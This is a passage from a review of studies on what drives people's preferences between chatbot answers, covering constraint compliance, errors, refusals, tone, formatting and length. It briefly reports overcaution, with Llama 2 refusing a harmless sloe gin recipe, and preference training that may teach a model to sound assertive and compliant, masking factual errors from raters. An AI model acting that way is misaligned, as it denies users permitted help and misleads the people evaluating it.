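The one fully labelled pair that Li and colleagues print shows how the properties overlap. A user wanted an itinerary for a day in Paris with no museums and preferably vegan meals. One answer had 102 words and met all five constraints that GPT-4-Turbo found. The other had 346 words and a higher score for rich information, but it included a museum visit, and its constraint scores averaged 2.2 out of 3. The user chose the short one. GPT-4-Turbo recorded the museum visit as a broken constraint, as a moderate error for contradicting the request, and as opposition to the user's stated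 preferences. The regression therefore divides the effect of one mistake among three properties, which probably makes the weight on constraints too low.

This overlap also affects how to interpret people's preference for answers that supported their views. If "no museums" counts as an opinion, some of that preference comes from people wanting the itinerary they requested, rather than from the liking for sycophancy that Li and colleagues infer.

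### Errors and admissions of limits

Voters cared about errors mainly when they were severe enough to ruin the answer. When all else was equal, the answer with fewer severe errors won 62.9% of the time on average across request types, compared with 52.5% for moderate errors and 49.0% for minor ones. When GPT-4-Turbo chose between the same answers, the figures were 76.2%, 58.0% and 50.1%. Minor errors were relatively rare, so their weight would have been close to zero regardless. But moderate errors were as common as severe ones, so rarity doesn't explain why they mattered so little. Voters may not have noticed them, or may not have minded.

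Voters also disliked answers in which the model admitted that it couldn't do something. Such admissions were among the three least preferred properties for nine of the eleven types of request. A model that admits a limit often leaves the task undone, so voters may have been reacting to the unfinished task more than to the admission.

Li and colleagues tested whether their results could help models win more comparisons. They told four models to write answers with the judge's three most preferred properties for each type of request, or with the three least preferred. Two of the authors acted as judges, comparing answers to 80 requests with answers by GPT-4-Turbo. Asking for preferred properties raised the models' win rates by between 0 and 3.75 percentage points, or at most three answers. Asking for disliked properties lowered them by between 2.5 and 20 points. The gains may have been small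 because the models' answers already had plenty of the preferred properties, or because some of the fitted weights reflect other things that good answers have in common, in which case adding the named property wouldn't help.

### Which faults lower a rating

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked for faults, and had people label them. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from four models and the rest from the human-written originals. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether it contained each of ten errors:

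- harmful or offensive content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting beyond the scope of a chatbot, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- failure to meet the prompt's formatting or length requirements
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information from the request
- self-contradiction

Using separate groups avoids a problem in the HelpSteer ratings, where a person who liked an answer could rate it higher on every attribute. The list covers two layers of compliance. Refusal and irrelevance are failures to do the task, and the formatting error covers some stated constraints. The list doesn't measure depth, so an answer could have none of the ten faults and still be too thin to be useful. The study therefore can't compare compliance with helpfulness directly.

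Hosking and colleagues fitted a Lasso regression, a method that sets weak weights to exactly zero. Each weight is the expected drop in the overall score when that error is present. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresented information had much smaller ones. The other four errors each occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so their zero weights don't show that people tolerate harmful content or bad grammar. Hosking and colleagues don't discuss the formatting error's weight.

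The large weight on refusal fits both helpfulness and instruction compliance as explanations of preference, because a model that refuses a reasonable request neither follows the instruction nor helps the user.

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether people could judge each fault separately. They sometimes replaced an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. These replacements scored badly for relevance, as expected. But annotators also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though the instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find faults to match it. Ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting didn't show this effect, perhaps because they are easier to check.

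### How an assertive tone hides errors

Hosking and colleagues then ran an experiment on tone. To each prompt they added a hidden instruction for the model to sound authoritative, sound cautious and uncertain, use complex language, or use simple language. This produced 1,500 answers. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, marked their errors, and rated their assertiveness and complexity. Because changing the tone might also change the number of real errors, the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves.

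Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers thought the cautious answers had more factual errors than answers with no instruction about tone, but the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers under the cautious instruction.

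Ratings of overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. As Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, good answers may sound more assertive, so these figures don't show that tone caused the higher ratings. The evidence on factual errors is stronger because the researchers deliberately changed the tone and had their own error counts to compare with the ratings. However, their counts are not fully independent, since they knew what they were testing.

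Tone did not significantly change how many formatting or relevance errors people reported. That makes sense, because a person can check a requested format by looking at the answer, but has to already know or look up whether a claim is true. If this holds more widely, an assertive model could gain an undeserved reputation for accuracy more easily than for following instructions.

Hosking and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences could make this worse. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained on such preferences with reinforcement learning, was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. It also changed its style more when told to. In one example, when a user asks how to make sloe gin without specifying a tone, Llama 2 warns that making it may be illegal and gives no recipe. When told to be authoritative, it enthusiastically begins a recipe. Hosking and colleagues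 believe the training may have taught the model to prioritize appearing compliant over being useful. They call their evidence preliminary, and the models they compare also differ in other ways.

### Finding qualities without a list

Both studies could only find effects for qualities the researchers had thought to list. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used an algorithm to find the qualities in seven datasets. They removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, and worked in three steps.

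They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted answer B's embedding from answer A's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to summarise these differences using 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does. At this stage the features are still unlabelled numbers.

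To find out what each feature meant, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs with extreme values for that feature and asked it what distinguished the answers. GPT-5-mini then applied that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if GPT-5-mini's labels correlated significantly with the feature's values.

Finally, they fitted a logistic regression for each feature, controlling for the difference in word count. They report the results as changes in win rate. A change of +20 points means an answer wins about 60% of the time when it has more of the feature and 40% when the other answer does.

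| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
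| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply | +44 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertain or evasive instead of direct | −14 | 23% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Long explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | 20% |

The researchers also report how often each feature appears, so we can separate how much a feature affects a choice from how many choices it accounts for. On Arena, a refusal affects the outcome more than formatting does, but the answers differ in formatting almost three times as often as in refusal. In 1,000 pairs, formatting would account for about 43 wins beyond chance and refusal for about 25.

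Movva and colleagues found that direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting predicted preferences consistently across datasets. Directness is close to what this report calls doing the task, and concrete suggestions also count towards helpfulness. The results therefore show that people want a real answer to what they asked, but not whether they value it for following their instructions or for being useful.

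The method also shows which preferences a dataset can reveal. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, which differed in tone and in whether they engaged with the subject. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately diverse values, so its features mostly concern content, such as budget choices or community ties. An analyst with only Community Alignment would have had little chance to discover how much people dislike refusals.

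The method can barely detect whether an answer obeys a constraint, because its features come only from the answers. An answer of 200 words looks the same whether the user set a limit of 100 words or 300. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt improved predictions only slightly on average. They suggest that an answer often implies what the user asked for, as when it begins by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000. That may be true of topics and budgets, but an answer that breaks a word limit usually won't mention the limit. The only Arena feature about disobeying an instruction is failing to give a one-word answer when the user asked for one. It appeared in 1% of pairs and raised an answer's win rate by just 2 points, which could easily be chance with so few pairs.

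### Preferences that reverse between datasets

The autoencoder learned different features for each dataset, which makes the datasets hard to compare. Movva and colleagues therefore chose 12 general features and had a language model label them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Several features helped answers in some datasets and hurt them in others. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted win rate on Arena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. An informal tone helped on Arena but was the most disliked of the 12 features in PRISM. Reddit users preferred answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment annotators didn't.

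The largest conflict is over harmful requests. Arena voters strongly disliked refusals, but Movva and colleagues found that, in the clearest cases, the refusals were usually correct and the winning answers were often unsafe. HH-RLHF annotators, by contrast, preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. Whether following an instruction helps or hurts an answer can therefore depend on the instruction and on who is judging, and a single weight for compliance would hide this.

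A feature's description can be misleading even when its effect is real. Answers in Community Alignment that emphasised sustainability did much worse, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. In one example, a user asks for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the losing answer recommends renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Movva and colleagues conclude that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. The annotators probably preferred answers that addressed the user's goal, rather than disliking the topic itself.

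### Which older findings hold up

The 2023 and 2024 studies used models that are now very old, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2. Movva and colleagues used more recent Arena votes, which cover models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The newer votes confirm that people dislike refusals. Hosking and colleagues counted only refusals of reasonable requests, but Arena voters also dislike refusals of harmful ones. Annotators in the safety datasets, however, prefer that harmful requests be refused. In PKU-SafeRLHF, one of these datasets, an answer that fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing has a win rate 34 points lower.

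The newer results also support part of the finding on assertiveness. People marked down uncertainty and evasion in HH-RLHF and PRISM, and cautious framing on Arena. But in PRISM, where many conversations were about contentious subjects, they also marked down answers that asserted definite opinions (−8 points) and answers that declined to give any opinion (−14). So people seem to want a substantive answer more than a confident one. The newer study did not test whether people overlooked more errors in confident answers, so the evidence for that still comes from the 2023 experiment.

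Formatting looks more important than it did in 2024. It ranked in the top three for only one of the eleven types of request in the study by Li and colleagues, but it had the largest positive effect in the newer Arena data. Rich, structured detail had a much smaller effect in the Arena data, at +3 points after controlling for length. The two studies define these qualities differently and adjust for different things, so their methods may explain some of the change.

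The newer study can't confirm or overturn the earlier results on constraints and severe errors. Its features don't capture constraints, and Movva and colleagues think text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness either.

### How models rank the same qualities

Most of the labels in these studies come from language models, so it matters whether models judge answers as people do. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares human and model preferences using a method called PROFILE. A factor's score is the number of answer pairs in which the preferred answer has more of that factor, minus the number in which it has less, divided by the total number of pairs, with some rules for ties. A score of 1 means that the preferred answer always has more of the factor, and −1 means that it always has less.

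For summaries of Reddit posts, people's highest scores were for matching the original's intent (0.596) and formality (0.594). Oh and colleagues then asked models to write summaries that would deserve each mark from 1 to 5, and treated a higher-marked summary as the one the model preferred. GPT-4o's score for length was 0.978, so the summaries it wrote for higher marks were almost always longer. Those summaries also used more words that weren't in the original, which people tended to dislike.

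Models matched people's preferences much better as judges than as writers. Across the study's three tasks, the highest correlation between a model's ranking of factors and people's was 0.822 when the model chose between existing answers and 0.289 when it wrote its own. This is reassuring for studies that use models to label answers, since labelling is more like judging than writing. But PROFILE itself used GPT-4o to measure most of its factors, so its results can't fully test whether such labels are sound.

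### Labels, overlaps and omissions

The labels in the study by Li and colleagues seem to fit GPT-4-Turbo's judgements of the answers better than people's. A regression on those labels matched 87% of GPT-4-Turbo's choices, compared with 78% of people's. This complicates the claim that people are less sensitive to errors than models are. If GPT-4-Turbo wrongly labelled an answer as containing an error, it would probably also choose the other answer, while a person who saw no error wouldn't. The false alarm would then make the person seem less sensitive to errors than the model. Four of the authors reviewed a sample and agreed with 160 of the 188 errors that GPT-4-Turbo reported, so false alarms can explain only part of the gap. Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers miss errors, in an experiment where people did all the labelling.

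Labels for constraints were less reliable than labels for rich information. The reviewers agreed with the constraint scores for 21 of 26 answers, and with the rich-information ratings for 94 of 100. Random mistakes in a label usually push its weight towards zero. If compliant answers truly win 70% of the time, but one in five of the recorded differences isn't real, the measured win rate falls to 66%. Word counts need no judgement, so random mistakes in the constraint labels would make constraints look less important relative to length. Such mistakes therefore don't weaken the finding that constraints came first.

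Overlapping properties complicate every study. When the cautious instruction made models refuse more often, crowdworkers also reported more formatting and relevance errors, because a refusal doesn't look like a summary or a product description. A single failure is then counted under three properties. Li and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues fitted all their properties together, which divides a shared effect among them, but the division can be unstable. Movva and colleagues mostly fitted one feature at a time and adjusted only for length, so the same effect can appear in full under several related features, and their estimates shouldn't be added together.

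We can estimate how much the automatically discovered features leave out by comparing them with a reward model trained on the same choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.700 on Arena and the reward model scored 0.716. On HH-RLHF, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model scored 0.789, so most of what could be predicted there came from something the features missed. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies the same kind of method to six datasets and also reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the predictable preference, but those concepts need not include compliance.

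Even the study with the best data on constraints lacks a good measure of helpfulness to compare them with. GPT-4-Turbo rated rich information without seeing the request, and the researchers told it to go by first impressions and ignore inaccuracy, so pages of irrelevant or false detail could get full marks. When constraints predict crowd judgements better than rich information does, the comparison is with the amount of information in an answer, which is different from how much the answer helps the person who asked.

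This gap could also inflate the weight on constraints. A more capable model will tend to follow instructions better and give more useful answers, so if usefulness has no label of its own, the weight on meeting constraints may also reflect usefulness. None of the three regressions includes which model wrote each answer. Adding this would show whether people still prefer the compliant answer when both answers come from equally capable models.

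## Depth and specificity, or merely length

When people asked for advice on Chatbot Arena, rich information was the best predictor of their votes and length was the second best. Richer answers are usually longer, so both results could reflect a single preference. People may value what the extra words tell them, or they may take a long, neatly laid out answer as a sign of quality without reading much of it. Only the first is a preference for helpfulness, so if people mostly like length, some of the evidence that depth matters more than compliance reflects length instead.

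### What people want from long explanations

Long-form question answering covers questions that need several sentences of explanation, such as why the sky is blue. Two studies fitted weights to judgements of such answers. Their results differ on how much accuracy matters, and neither study fully separates depth from length.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) pools 1.3 million pairs of answers to about 300,000 questions. Nearly all the pairs come from SHP-2, a dataset built from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In SHP-2, a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score, since the earlier comment had more time to collect votes. Most of the preferences therefore come from ordinary forum users who never formally compared the two answers, and people rather than models wrote most of the answers. The remaining pairs come from Chatbot Arena and from LFQA-Eval,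 in which experts and non-experts compared long answers.

The researchers used Llama 4 to keep only questions with a single, objective information need. This removed requests for advice, recommendations and creative writing, in which people often state constraints. They then scored both answers in each of 5,074 sampled pairs on nine criteria and fitted a logistic regression to people's choices. About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

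| Criterion | What it covers | How the researchers scored it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Logical, cohesive organisation | Language model | 0.591 |
| Completeness | Covering everything the question asks | Language model | 0.407 |
| Conciseness | Informing without redundancy | Formula based on word types | 0.175 |
| Use of examples | A concrete supporting example | Language model | 0.121 |
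| Fluency | Clear communication | Language model | 0.092 |
| Factuality | Accurate, verifiable claims | Claim-checking tool | 0.052 |
| Specificity | Precision and depth over general statements | Trained classifier | 0.042 |
| Grammar | Correct, formal writing | Grammar checker | −0.038 |
| Relevance | Directly addressing the question | Language model | −0.308 |

If these weights apply to points on a scale from 1 to 5, an answer that leads by one point on coherence should win about 64% of the time, other things being equal. A one-point lead on completeness gives about 60%. A four-point lead on specificity, the largest possible, gives only 54%.

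The measure of specificity is doubtful, so its near-zero weight may not reflect people's tastes. The classifier comes from research on how company executives answer questions in earnings calls, and an executive who gives a definite sales figure is being specific in a different way from someone who explains a mechanism in depth. Completeness is probably a better guide to depth here, but covering everything the question asks is also part of doing the task, so the weight on completeness fits both helpfulness and compliance.

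The negative weight on relevance is odd. Jahan and colleagues suggest that very detailed answers may score well on relevance and still lose. They also suggest that relevance and grammar may barely differ between the two answers, which could explain grammar's small weight but hardly explains relevance's large negative one. Another possibility is that relevance overlaps heavily with coherence and completeness. Language models scored all three, and relevance's weight may not mean much when the regression also includes the other two.

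The regression has no term for length, and the conciseness score doesn't control for it, because a long answer can be free of redundancy. Complete answers tend to need more words, so the weight on completeness may partly reflect a preference for length. Jahan and colleagues say verbosity bias doesn't affect their model, but its weights come from people's choices and could include that bias through completeness.

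People seem to favor longer answers less than some language models do. When GPT-4o judged these pairs, it disagreed with the human verdict in 419 cases and picked the longer answer in 248 of them. The regression matched 68% of human choices and GPT-4o matched 69%, so each missed nearly a third.

### Accuracy against amount of information

The second study kept length within a narrower range. *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment* (Kamoda, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used 300 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with four answers to each: the top-rated human answer, another human answer chosen at random, and two answers from ChatGPT, one of them in a casual style. ChatGPT was instructed to write 75 to 100 words. Its answers and the top-rated human ones had average lengths within 5% of each other, while the random human answers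 were about a fifth shorter.

The annotators were native English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The researchers began with 700 workers and kept the 201 who did well on a qualifying test and a trial round. Three workers rated each answer and were given ten relevant web pages to help them check facts. They rated overall acceptability and factuality from 0 to 3, amount of information from −1 (not enough) to 1 (too much), and formality from −1 (too casual) to 1 (too formal). For the last two, 0 was ideal.

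Kamoda and colleagues converted the three specific ratings into distances from the ideal, where 0 is ideal and 1 is as bad as the scale allows. They then fitted a weight to each distance:

Acceptability = 3 − 2.048 × (factuality distance) − 0.739 × (information distance) − 0.335 × (formality distance)

A short human answer to the question of why we hate our own recorded voice got average ratings of 1.7 for factuality, −1 for amount of information and −0.7 for formality. The formula subtracts about 0.9 points for accuracy, 0.7 for missing information and 0.2 for casual style, which predicts an acceptability of 1.1. The annotators' average was 1.0. On answers not used to fit the formula, its predictions had a correlation of 0.853 with the annotators' ratings.

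Kamoda and colleagues conclude that factuality is the most predictive of the three, with 2.8 times the weight of information. However, that ratio compares an entirely inaccurate answer with one that doesn't say enough. Factuality has three steps between best and worst, while information has only one step in each direction from the ideal amount. One step down in factuality takes off 0.68 points, slightly less than the 0.74 for one step away from the ideal amount of information.

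A decision tree fitted to the same ratings avoids this problem with units. Factuality accounted for 69% of its predictive power, information for 20% and formality for 11%. These percentages are closer to a measure of how much each factor explained in this set of answers than of how strongly each one influences preference. ChatGPT nearly always gave about the right amount of information in about the right tone, so accuracy had more opportunity to affect the result.

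The annotators also picked a favourite from each set of four answers, and chose one of ChatGPT's 83% of the time. In the 50 longest explanations of these choices, they mentioned the amount of information most often, ahead of factuality and formality, even though accuracy had the largest of the weights fitted to the ratings. Kamoda and colleagues think the rating form may have influenced which qualities people mentioned.

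Some of the weight on factuality may also reflect raters' general approval of an answer, a problem Hosking and colleagues found in crowdworkers' error reports. The same people gave all the ratings here, and their agreement on factuality was only 0.31.

The two studies disagree about accuracy less than they seem to. Kamoda and colleagues gave people sources and asked them to check each answer. Most of the voters in LFQA-HP-1M had no such help, so they couldn't reward accuracy they had no way of seeing. A separate tool measured the accuracy of the answers afterwards.

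Both studies suggest that people want answers to cover enough, which supports a preference for helpfulness over mere length. But Kamoda and colleagues' formula penalizes too much information and too little equally, so we can't tell from it whether people mind excess less than omission. Length had a correlation of only 0.22 with acceptability, but a study with answers ranging from 50 to 800 words could have found a much stronger one.

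### Taking style out of a ranking

A company could climb Chatbot Arena's public ranking by making its model write more, so the organisers had a practical reason to separate length from quality. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a method called style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The post first appeared as *Does style matter?* (2024), credited to LMSYS, the research group behind the site.

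Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley-Terry model, a logistic model in which every language model has one score and the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that one beats the other. Style control adds further terms:

log-odds that A's answer beats B's = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β is a language model's score. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and each γ is that feature's fitted weight. The four features are length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Length is in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

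The researchers calculate the length difference, z, by dividing the difference between the two answers' token counts by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens has a z of about 0.02 against one of 500, while an answer of 40 tokens has a z of 0.33 against one of 20. Both differences are 20 tokens, but a reader would notice only the second.

The regression can separate a model's effect from that of its style because each model's answers vary in length. If a model does well mainly when its answer is the longer one, the regression attributes that success to length and the model's own score falls. Unlike the regressions in the previous section, this one accounts for which model wrote each answer, so it allows for the possibility that better models write more.

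The ranking changed noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B reached third. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found that length had by far the largest effect of the four features. (Headings and length also get weights of their own in a study of personalised answers, covered later.)

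The researchers caution that the votes are observational and that longer answers may really be better, as when a model explains its reasoning on a difficult question. They hoped to run randomised trials to settle the matter.

The regression also gives each feature one weight for all requests, so a longer answer gets the same credit whether the user wanted detail or set a limit of 50 words. If voters penalize long answers only when they break a limit, those votes will slightly lower the general weight on length, and the ranking won't show why.

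LMArena, now called Arena, has since extended the approach in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added the number of emojis and a five-level rating of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Arena again warns that positive answers could also be better ones. It describes both methods as part of continuing research to break preferences down into components such as tone, helpfulness and formatting.

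Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes the same technique applied to other biases. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and it began counting those votes in May. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its rankings for text, images, search and documents. It also notes that these chats contain more hard prompts, coding and instruction following than its usual comparisons, so compliance may now have more influence on the ranking.

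### Splitting a win rate into two parts

Style control treats length as something to subtract. Another approach is to ask why length helps. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that an answer's quality has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability doesn't depend on length, and includes correctness, consistency and a lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it usually grows with length. The researchers estimate it with conditional entropy, which roughly measures how much the answer contains beyond what the instruction already implies. On this account, length helps an answer with the judge only by making room for information.

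This theory is mainly about LLM judges. In the main experiments, GPT-4 wrote ordinary and altered answers to 805 instructions, then chose between each altered answer and the ordinary one. An altered answer that was neither better nor worse would win 50% of the time.

Hu and colleagues changed desirability by telling GPT-4 to be biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, while keeping information mass about the same. These answers won much less than half the time. They also repeated the ordinary answer three times, which added length but no information, and its win rate fell below 50% too. They changed information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. The detailed answers did better than the ordinary ones, and the concise answers did worse.

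More words didn't always help, even when GPT-4 wrote new text. The researchers asked it for answers in five length ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average length of answer | Win rate with GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% |
| 355 words | 47.3% |
| 541 words | 62.6% |
| 708 words | 71.2% |
| 913 words | 67.0% |

GPT-4 strongly prefers long answers, but this preference has a limit. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent.

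The results could matter for people too, because developers train models on preferences that also favor longer answers. In 14 common preference datasets, the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. Ten reward models all scored GPT-4's detailed answers highest on average and its concise answers lowest.

### People's choices at similar lengths

Hu and colleagues also used the five sets of answers to make a fairer test, called AdapAlpaca. It compares each answer with a GPT-4 reference from the same length range, instead of using the same reference for every answer. For example, a 450-word answer is compared with a reference of 400 to 600 words.

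They checked this test with 25 people who work on language models or do research in the technology industry. The participants saw two answers side by side in random order, and five people judged each part of the dataset. Their choices are some of the most direct evidence on whether people still prefer detail when both answers are about the same length.

| Answers from | Instruction | Win rate against the usual reference | Win rate against a reference of similar length |
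|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 | Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Concise | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | Detailed | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Concise | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Detailed | 45.5% | 40.0% |

With GPT-4, the advantage of detailed answers over an even split fell from 11.6 points to 6.0 when the answers compared were similar in length. The gap between detailed and concise answers also roughly halved. With the other two models, that gap shrank by only about 14%. If people simply preferred whichever answer was longer, it should have shrunk much more.

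But the matching is loose. Each range is 200 words wide, and the references in the shortest range average 146 words, so a concise answer of 40 words could still count as matched. Length could therefore explain some of the remaining disadvantage of concise answers.

The reference also changes between the two columns. A detailed 500-word answer is compared with another 500-word answer, which probably contains more detail than the usual reference. The test therefore shows which answer uses its length better, but not how much people value more depth.

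In one example, the prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while the human judges preferred a much shorter one. Hu and colleagues argue that such a simple question didn't justify so much text. When both answers were long, GPT-4 and the human judges agreed.

The same test shows roughly how much preference training improves a model beyond making it wordier. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the TÜLU 2 model before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training made the answers 39% to 45% longer. For the largest model, it raised the win rate by 8.3 points against the usual reference answers and by 7.0 points against reference answers of similar length. Length therefore seems to explain only part of the gain, but GPT-4 was the judge, so this is not evidence about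 human preferences.

### Reasoning and nuance in real conversations

In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analysed 7,960 conversations from PRISM, whose participants came from 74 countries. Participants started the conversations themselves, saw two to four answers and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

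The researchers used Perspective API, a Google tool for analysing online comments, to estimate the probability that each answer showed attributes such as reasoning and nuance. The tool's definition of reasoning includes making "specific or well-reasoned points", and its definition of nuance includes contributing useful detail or context. Both are close to what this report means by depth. The two probabilities had a correlation of about 0.9, so the researchers multiplied them to make a single variable. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer got the highest score.

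Reasoning and nuance together were the strongest predictor, with a weight of 1.036. Curiosity, which includes asking follow-up questions, had a weight of 0.324, and telling a personal story had a weight of −0.441. Respect and compassion had no clear effect in the regression.

Kyrychenko and colleagues say that a 10-point rise in the probability of reasoning and nuance increased an answer's odds of scoring highest by 18.18%. They got this figure by dividing the effect of a rise from 0 to 100% by ten. But the effect compounds in a logistic model, so the correct figure is e^(0.1 × 1.036) − 1, or about 10.9%, which is smaller but still supports their finding.

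The effect also depends on the subject. By the same calculation, a 10-point rise increased the odds by about 8% when people talked about anything they liked, 14% when they discussed their values and 16% when they discussed something controversial. People may want several points of view more on a contested question than in a recipe. Users who thought AI should reflect their own values gave less weight to reasoning and nuance than other users.

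The regression controls for differences between models, so the result doesn't simply mean that better models reason more. But it has no term for length. An answer with several well-argued points is nearly always longer than one without them, and a refusal or one-line reply will usually score low on both attributes.

Movva and colleagues adjusted for length in PRISM and still found a strong preference for informative answers over refusals and brief replies. This makes it less likely that people were only rewarding length, although an informative answer and a refusal differ in much more than depth.

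### How a length control can remove real depth

Depth makes an answer longer, because explaining a second option or giving a reason takes words. A study that controls for length in its regression therefore also removes some of the effect of depth.

Suppose voters care only about the number of useful points in an answer, not its length. Each extra point takes 100 words, and an answer with one more point wins 65% of the time. One model always makes one more point than another, so it should win 65% of their comparisons. If the regression records length but not useful points, it will estimate from the other votes that an answer with 100 extra words wins 65% of the time. It will then attribute the first model's advantage to length and score the two models as equally good.

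Now suppose voters like longer answers whether or not they contain more useful points. The votes and word counts could be the same, but this time correcting for length would be right. No regression on those votes could distinguish the two situations, because the data don't include voters' reasons for preferring an answer.

Correcting for length can change a win rate considerably. AlpacaEval, the test that Hu and colleagues built on, offers a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to remove the part of a model's success that is associated with length. In the human judgements they collected, people preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its usual ones only 10.8% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate was 35.2%. People preferred the detailed answers 61.6% of the time, and the length-controlled win rate was 54.1%. Hu and colleagues treat these gaps as a fault in the correction.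 But the correction isn't meant to reproduce people's choices, so the gaps alone can't show whether it removed a bias or a reasonable preference for fuller answers.

Measuring depth as well as length helps, but labels for depth are less exact than word counts, the same problem that arose with constraints. Since depth and length usually occur together, the regression attributes some of depth's effect to length. This could be one reason why rich, structured detail had such a small effect in the length-adjusted Arena results from Movva and colleagues.

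Fitting the weights both with and without length is therefore useful. If depth and length both help an answer, leaving length out will usually overstate the effect of depth, and including it will usually understate that effect. The true effect should lie between the two estimates, unless some other quality, such as accuracy, distorts both.

### A design that would separate them

An experiment could do better by varying depth and length independently. For each request, a researcher would prepare four answers:

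| | 150 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Few specific points | Short and general | General, with padding |
| Many specific points | Short and dense | The same points, with padding |

The two answers in each column have the same length, so a preference between them must come from depth or something that changed with it. The two in each row make the same points, so a preference between them shows whether people like extra words that add nothing. All four should come from the same model, use the same layout and be equally accurate. The people who made the requests should judge the answers, since they know which details are useful.

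Hu and colleagues have already tested length without useful depth, using answers pasted three times or filled with unrelated detail. However, the published human results cover only the concise answers, the detailed ones and a third set written to be detailed, relevant and logical. It is still unknown whether people would reject the padding as firmly as GPT-4 did.

The matched-length pairs are hard to write. Fitting twice as many points into 150 words means cutting examples and transitions, so the dense answer may be harder to read. A reader might reject it for that reason, and the researcher would then underestimate how much that reader values depth. A model asked to shorten a long answer tends to drop content, as the claim-by-claim counts in the next section show. A researcher could reduce both problems by checking that the points match within each row and asking a separate group to rate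 how easy each answer is to read.

The same four answers could also test compliance. If half the prompts set a limit of 200 words, the longer answers would break it and the shorter ones would not. Because the answers would be the same in both halves, the change in people's choices would measure how much the limit itself matters to them.

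## Answers that obey a constraint but say less

A 200-word limit leaves less room for content, so answers that obey it will usually say less. But answers can also get much shorter under a constraint that doesn't limit length, such as a ban on commas. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added "Do not use any commas in your response" to ordinary questions. The average answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, fell from 685 tokens to 297, and nearly all the shorter answers obeyed the ban.

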